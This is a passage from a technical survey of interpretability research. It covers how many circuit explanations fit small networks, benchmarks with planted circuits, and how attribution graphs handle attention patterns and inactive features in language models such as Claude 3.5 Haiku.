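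The second result is more troubling than the first because the 159 matches passed tests based on interventions, which are supposed to distinguish mechanisms that give the same outputs. In the first result, the 85 circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may differ only in parts that have no effect, and the consistent descriptions only had to fit activations from normal runs.

Part of the problem is that these interventions only swap in values from other inputs. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so there are very few distinct states to swap in. A larger task would offer many more. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but not beyond that.

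Making the networks larger instead increased the number of explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by much smaller layers. The small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue through any of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209.

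Language models are much larger than these networks, which makes the problem worse, but they also do far more with the same parts, which should reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not occur in large models, but say that anyone who thinks so should show why. They also discuss the view that an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction and control, in which case having several might not matter. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's errors, but it doesn't help much with questions about what the model did, such as whether it calculated an answer or looked it up.

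### Planted circuits

Other researchers have tried to make networks with known circuits that are more like ordinary language models. The Tracr compiler produces transformers with no superposition, and most of their weights and activations are zero. A method could do well on such a network by exploiting its sparsity.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train new transformers to follow the compiled ones. The training has three parts:

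1. It assigns each part of the known circuit to an attention head or MLP in the new transformer, and trains the transformer to give the right answers.
2. It takes a part of the circuit and replaces its value with the value from another input, does the same to the matching part of the transformer, and trains the two to give the same output.
3. It makes similar replacements in heads and MLPs that have no match in the circuit, and trains the transformer not to change its output.

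Earlier work had used only the first two parts. Gupta and colleagues found that a transformer trained this way could pass every test on the matched components while the unmatched heads and MLPs still contributed somewhat to its output. Adding the third part made their effect much smaller. The main models passed both kinds of replacement test on all the validation data, and their weights looked much more like those of normally trained transformers.

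Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. On the 16 main models, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, was clearly better at finding the known circuits than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The difference had been much less clear in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version with integrated gradients was close to ACDC.

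These models are good for testing methods that look for important heads and MLPs. They aren't yet suitable for testing transcoder features, because each model does only one task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves too few features for superposition. They are also very small. The indirect-object model has six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

The *Sparse Transformer* testbed addresses the lack of natural text by using a model trained on children's stories. The model's true units are known, but the algorithm that connects them is not. A transcoder reconstructed one layer with an error of 1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a sparse autoencoder with the same number of features and sparsity. The transcoder's features also matched the neurons' true output vectors better, with an average similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465.

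Even so, 0.709 is low for a substitute that could have copied the MLP exactly and had almost no reconstruction error. To study how superposition arises, the testbed's creators also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer's 8,192 sparse ones. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the originals. One could train a transcoder on this smaller MLP and check whether it recovers the original neurons. Those neurons would be only approximately the right answer, because the smaller MLP has an error of 7.8 per cent.

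### From small networks to large ones

A small network can prove that a failure is possible and show what causes it, as the Boolean network does for skipped steps. In that network, an intervention on e detects the skipped steps, but reconstruction error doesn't. The network can't show how often the failure happens in a language model. The CLT was trained on all 16 of the toy network's possible inputs, while a language model constantly receives new text.

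Real models whose mechanism is partly known can help close this gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had found important for addition. In open transcoders for the same layer, features that copied these neurons were the only ones with strong effects on addition. Removing these features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Other features in the transcoders seemed related to addition but mattered much less, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. Without the earlier work on neurons, it would have been harder to tell the two groups of features apart.

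### Which repairs researchers have tried

For CLTs, the most direct fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers is penalized about four times as much as writing to one. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising change but hadn't tried it when they proposed it. One reader who had used such a penalty on CLTs for Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, and found the penalty's strength harder to set. This report is informal, but there is reason to expect the small change, because the tanh function brings a strongly active feature's penalty close to its maximum however the decoder vectors' lengths are added up.

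Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within five layers, but long chains of copies would again need several features. Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons, or penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers. That penalty could create meaningless features in layers that do little.

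Jacobian matching has worked in Olah's toy model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a simpler change on a layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting each feature's encoder at the direction of a real neuron instead of a random one. After training, 92 per cent of features were still fairly similar to a neuron, up from 11 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Much of this similarity may remain only because training barely moves many features from where they start. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether these transcoders also respond to interventions more like the MLP does.

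## Attention patterns and inactive features missing from the graph

Better transcoders would reduce the error in attribution graphs but leave two gaps. A graph shows what attention heads copied from one token to another, but not why they attended to the token they copied from. It also includes only active features, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. Even a graph without error nodes could therefore leave out the step that decided the answer.

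### What freezing attention removes

The output of an attention head at position p is

Σⱼ attention(p, j) · W_OV xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The attention weights come from a score for each position up to p,

score(p, j) = xₚᵀ W_QK xⱼ,

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. (The formula leaves out a constant scale factor and, in many models, an adjustment for the distance between tokens.)

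A feature at position j can affect position p through an attention head's OV circuit, which copies the feature to p. It can also affect p through the QK circuit by changing the attention scores, which changes what the head copies from every position. Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so only the OV effect produces an edge.

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where this mattered little. They also found many prompts for which it made their graphs "essentially useless", and they published two of these failures.

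In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. It shows only that the model produced "Sally" because the name had occurred before. It omits the induction step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because that token came after "Aunt" and the current token is also "Aunt". The graph could look the same if the head had attended to "Sally" only because it was the most recent name. Researchers could already explain induction in two-layer models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might count as a step backwards here.

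The other failure occurs on a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku correctly answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the "B" token and a feature active on tokens following "(b)". If Haiku had wrongly answered C, the graph could have been equivalent, with features for C in place of those for B.

Ameisen and colleagues looked further by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important for the answer. The researchers guessed that a head at the end of the prompt attends to the correct option because of these features and copies its letter. But the model might instead attach a shared tag to "B" and "1945" and use the tag to attend directly to the letter. Their usual interventions could not settle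 such questions because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

To explain a score, researchers can write the residual stream at each of the two positions as a sum of features and multiply out the product. With qᵢ for the activations of features at the query position, kⱼ for those at the key position, and uᵢ and vⱼ for their directions, the score is

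Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ),

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature. The part in brackets is the weight of the pair, which depends only on the features' directions and the head's own weights.

In this constructed example, two features are active at each position:

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Pair weight | Contribution |
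|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (2) | K1 (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Q1 (2) | K2 (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Q2 (1) | K1 (1.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q2 (1) | K2 (1) | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 3.5. If the head can attend to only one other position, with a score of 1.5, the attention weight is

e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^1.5) = 0.88.

Without Q1, the score falls to 0.3. If the other score stays at 1.5, the weight drops to 0.23, so the head attends mostly to the other position.

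But Q1 belongs to the query, which the head compares with every position, so removing it would normally change the other score too. If Q1 supplied 1.2 of the other position's 1.5, both scores would fall to 0.3 and the weight would be 0.5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a pair of features that adds 3.0 at every position doesn't affect where the head attends. The largest pairs at one position therefore can't explain where the head attends unless the reader also knows what contributed to the scores at the other positions.

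The number of feature pairs is also a problem. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 50 tokens has 1,275 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself and with every earlier one, so a single head has about 12.75 million terms.

Most of these terms may be negligible. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits attention along directions taken from the head's own weights. In a toy model, a few terms were enough only when the features that the head responds to were present. In Pythia heads that take part in the indirect-object task, the splits generally became sparser during training. This suggests that models learn to form attention from a small number of matches, at least in heads already known to be important.

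### Attention spread over several heads

An explanation of one head may also cover only part of a behaviour, because a network may spread one attention behaviour over many heads, each of which also does other things. Researchers call this attention superposition. It is similar to the way a network may spread a concept over many neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to study attention in an 18-layer model. These transcoders replace an attention layer with features that are each computed at one token and moved to others. Each feature moves according to its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

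They took this as moderate support for attention superposition and asked readers to treat all of their results as preliminary. That caution is reasonable, because restricting a substitute usually makes it fit worse even if the restriction is correct. They also found signs that the same information spans layers. A single sparse autoencoder for the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

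Attribution graphs make this harder to study because one edge can combine many routes. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can pass through one head or none at each layer, which gives 13⁵ (about 371,000) routes. The edge sums all of them, so it doesn't show which heads contributed.

### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, reduced the number of routes by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of Haiku. Their edges join features in adjacent layers, so a signal can pass through at most one head per edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the contribution of head h to the edge is

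aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · attention_h,

where the a's are activations, the v's are feature directions, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and attention_h is its attention weight between the two positions. The researchers find the heads with the largest contributions, then list the pairs of features that make up those heads' scores.

Without transcoders, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error and produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

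On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. A feature for such names is active on "Sally" because earlier heads copied information there from the first "Aunt". Those heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr".

To test this account, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the "Sally" position, but only where the chosen heads calculate their attention scores. They didn't change what the heads would copy from that position. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature matters because it affects where the heads attend, which the original interventions couldn't test.

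They had to change about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, much like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Several matches can contribute to one attention score. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text has reached "Aunt Mary" again, features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features separately match each other. Pairs that mix these two kinds of feature contribute little. The researchers found further matches, so they regard this account as a great simplification. They also left out the effect of position, which presumably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

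For the multiple-choice question, the new graphs support the original guess about the "correct answer" features. The relevant heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism. They couldn't work out how Haiku recognizes 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

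### When the heads carry the answer

For one pair of prompts, the choice of attention head was more informative than the features at either end of an edge. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the right colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence for this. In both graphs, the feature that marked the statement as correct or incorrect received input from broadly similar features on "banana", which did not clearly explain why the answers differed.

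The difference was in the heads that carried the input. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and copies information that activates a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend when the two don't fit, and activate a feature for discordant statements. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while pairing it with "red" does the opposite.

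The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads. Moderate interventions changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", but changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger ones. The same heads responded differently to 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear evidence that Haiku first calculated the sum.

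The eigenvalues of the heads' W_QK matrices support the same conclusion without relying on feature labels. They tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Roughly, this means that similar directions at the two positions raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads.

This is the strongest case for adding attention to the graph, because someone who saw only features and edges would miss how Haiku distinguishes the two statements. However, all the experiments concern a few chosen prompts, and Kamath and colleagues report them mostly as changes in the model's top prediction. Their method explains the score at each position separately. It calculates negative contributions but doesn't automatically identify which ones kept a head from attending elsewhere.

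### What the same heads do on other text

An explanation based on one prompt may describe only a small part of what an attention head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention on a broad range of text and, on request, splits the head's scores and outputs into features. They used it to study four kinds of head in Haiku.

Heads for looser forms of induction were the easiest to explain. In a poem with the rhyme "dream" and "gleam", one such head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query features represent the vowel sound at the end of a line, and its key features represent a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would copy the next token, so only its QK circuit is unusual.

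Another head had three unrelated behaviours, one of which involves years. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". On many individual examples, attributions correctly traced the attention score to features for "1" and for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

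The head that selects multiple-choice answers also does other things, and none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, such as the sentiment of a text or the speaker in a dialogue. These cases activate entirely different features, but the head may treat them alike, because its key weights map features onto similar directions even when they are almost perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour, but they aren't sure, because they have no description precise enough to test on new text.

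They made more progress with a head that attends to places that don't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights make a country's query match the keys of its own cities less than those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17, but the average between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities is −0.47. The average between the query and the keys for foreign cities is +0.01.

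This evidence is unusually good because the sentences were designed to test a stated rule, and the measurements of the weights agree with the result. But the rule explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median across replacements with the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The rule explains why the weight for "Zambia" was below that median, but something else must explain why the weight for "Ivory Coast" was so far above it.

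### Replacing the attention layers

Researchers can replace attention heads with simpler ones, as transcoders replace MLPs, instead of explaining the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and training was difficult, so the researchers moved on to multi-token transcoders. These were easier to train, but they use the original attention patterns and so can't explain them.

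He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a replacement they call Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from each earlier token, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along a single direction. Only the most active heads at each token contribute to the output. Training minimizes the difference between the outputs of the Lorsa layer and the original attention layer. These are the sizes for the two models they studied:

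| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond to a current token such as "thank", and its keys respond to a "you" that came after the same token. Its work is divided almost equally between two original induction heads. About a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread over several original heads.

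In Llama, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar combination of rough size and last digit in Haiku's addition features.

He and colleagues also had a language model explain samples of Lorsa heads and of features from sparse autoencoders of the same size, and scored the explanations. Lorsa did significantly better in 6 of 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads therefore seem about as interpretable as autoencoder features.

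Lorsa's weak point is still its QK circuits. Each Lorsa head has a simple output, but it shares a full-size QK circuit with 63 other heads in Pythia or 127 in Llama. Smaller QK circuits made the reconstruction considerably worse, and He and colleagues suggest that attention may need many dimensions. They also found that most Lorsa heads were inactive, and that Lorsa's errors correlated with those of sparse autoencoders for the same layer. Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through their queries or keys, as the two heads of an induction circuit do.

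Lorsa also may not be mechanistically faithful. It is trained to produce the right output, so a Lorsa head could attend to the right token for a different reason than the original heads do. He and colleagues say the new QK circuits aren't just copies of the original ones. That may be necessary to separate mixed behaviours, but it means that explaining why a Lorsa head attends somewhere isn't enough to explain the model. One could test the explanation by changing the relevant features and checking whether the original heads' attention shifts in the same way.

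The OpenMOSS team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, released in April 2026 according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B*. In the resulting graphs, each attention node has a list of the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score. A feature's total is the sum of the contributions from all its pairs. In the constructed example, Q1's total is 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 and K1's is 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3. With 100 features on each side, there are 200 totals to read instead of 10,000 pairs, but the totals don't show which features matched. Neuronpedia describes how to use these graphs but reports no tests of whether they predict the effects of interventions.

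Jermyn and colleagues proposed a more direct way to avoid the quadratic number of pairs, called QK diagonalization. They train one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys, and allow each query feature to interact only with the key feature of the same number. A thousand features on each side then give a thousand possible interactions instead of a million. Unlike in Lorsa, they train the features to reproduce a particular head's original attention pattern. The underlying model may still use more complicated combinations that one-to-one pairing can only approximate.

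### Changing the model instead

One can also train the model itself to attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 trained this way with ordinary GPT-2. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90 per cent of the total attribution. In one example, it needed five heads to account for 80 per cent, while the ordinary model needed more than 40 heads.

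Far fewer attention scores then need explaining, and for each one, the researchers calculate how features affect its query and key. The graphs describe the retrained model's own attention, not a substitute for it. But they aren't evidence about ordinary GPT-2, which may use the extra heads and positions for something that the sparse model does differently.

### Features that matter by being off

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so they would be incomplete even if they fully explained attention. Omitting these features keeps the graphs readable, since a transcoder can have tens of millions of features and only a few hundred are active on a token. But it assumes that inactive features play no part in the answer.

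Lindsey and colleagues found a clear exception when they studied what determines whether Haiku answers a question about a person. Some of Haiku's features promote a reply that it can't answer. When the question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known people suppress these "can't answer" features. For an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, this suppression is missing.

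Suppose that a question about any person contributes 3.0 to a "can't answer" feature, and that a feature for known names contributes −4.0. These numbers are invented, but the structure follows the circuit:

| Name in the question | Input to the "can't answer" feature | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Known | 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 | 0 |

The graph for the known name shows the features that promote the answer but not the suppression that allowed the model to answer. This matters most for hallucinations. If the feature for known names is wrongly active on an unfamiliar name, the model may give a false answer. A graph of that answer would show where the false details came from but not why the model didn't decline.

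Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. Its incoming edges show what suppressed it, because the sum of its inputs, −1.0, is still well defined. But its outgoing edges are all zero, because each one is a multiple of the feature's activation, which is zero. The feature has no influence on the output, so the usual pruning would remove it again. To see its importance, researchers have to work out what it would have done at an activation of 3.0.

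Finding such features without knowing about them in advance is harder. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan may be one that Haiku suppresses when it can recall the answer. Using several pairs helps to exclude features that respond only to a particular name.

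This works only if the researcher chooses a contrast that brings out the missing feature. Someone who compared Michael Jordan with another famous athlete would find the "can't answer" features suppressed in both prompts. The method therefore loses some of the advantage of attribution graphs, which can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that needs no second prompt, in which one ablates each active feature in turn and records which inactive features become active. In the example, removing the feature for known names would raise the input to the "can't answer" feature from −1.0 to 3.0 and reveal that feature. But the search could miss redundant suppression. If two features each contributed −4.0, the input would be −5.0, and removing either one would still leave it at −1.0. Testing pairs of features would solve this case but require many more tests,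 since 1,000 active features form 499,500 pairs.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

Researchers can also study the connections between features directly from the weights, without any prompt, which includes connections to features that would be inactive on a given prompt. This has worked for narrow subjects. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the weights to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems they tested, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

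Across all subjects, interference between features that never occur together makes the connections much harder to interpret. The connection weights also leave out attention. Including it fully would require a separate weight for each head that could carry a signal between two features, and more weights for chains of heads. A researcher would also have to know when each head attends from one feature to the other.

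*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to estimate how features interact through attention. For each head in the next layer, it calculates the attention score between every pair of features, then applies softmax as though each feature had its own position. A feature counts as a query specialist if a few key features receive most of its attention, and as a key hub if it receives a lot of attention from its strongest queries. This can suggest what a feature is for, but no real prompt has one position for each feature. Interference is also a problem, because a key feature could rank highly for a query feature that it never occurs with in real text.

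Weighting the connections by how often and how strongly their features are active together filters out much of the interference, but it also reorders the connections that remain. A connection with a weight of 0.01 and a co-activation factor of 50 gets an adjusted weight of 0.5, while one with a weight of 1.0 and a factor of 0.1 gets only 0.1. The ranking then depends heavily on which features occur in the same texts, and less on how strongly the model connects them.

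The more effectively one feature inhibits another, the more the adjustment hides the inhibition. In the example with known and unknown names, the feature for known names always switches off the "can't answer" feature, so the adjusted weight is zero, the same as for two features connected only by interference.
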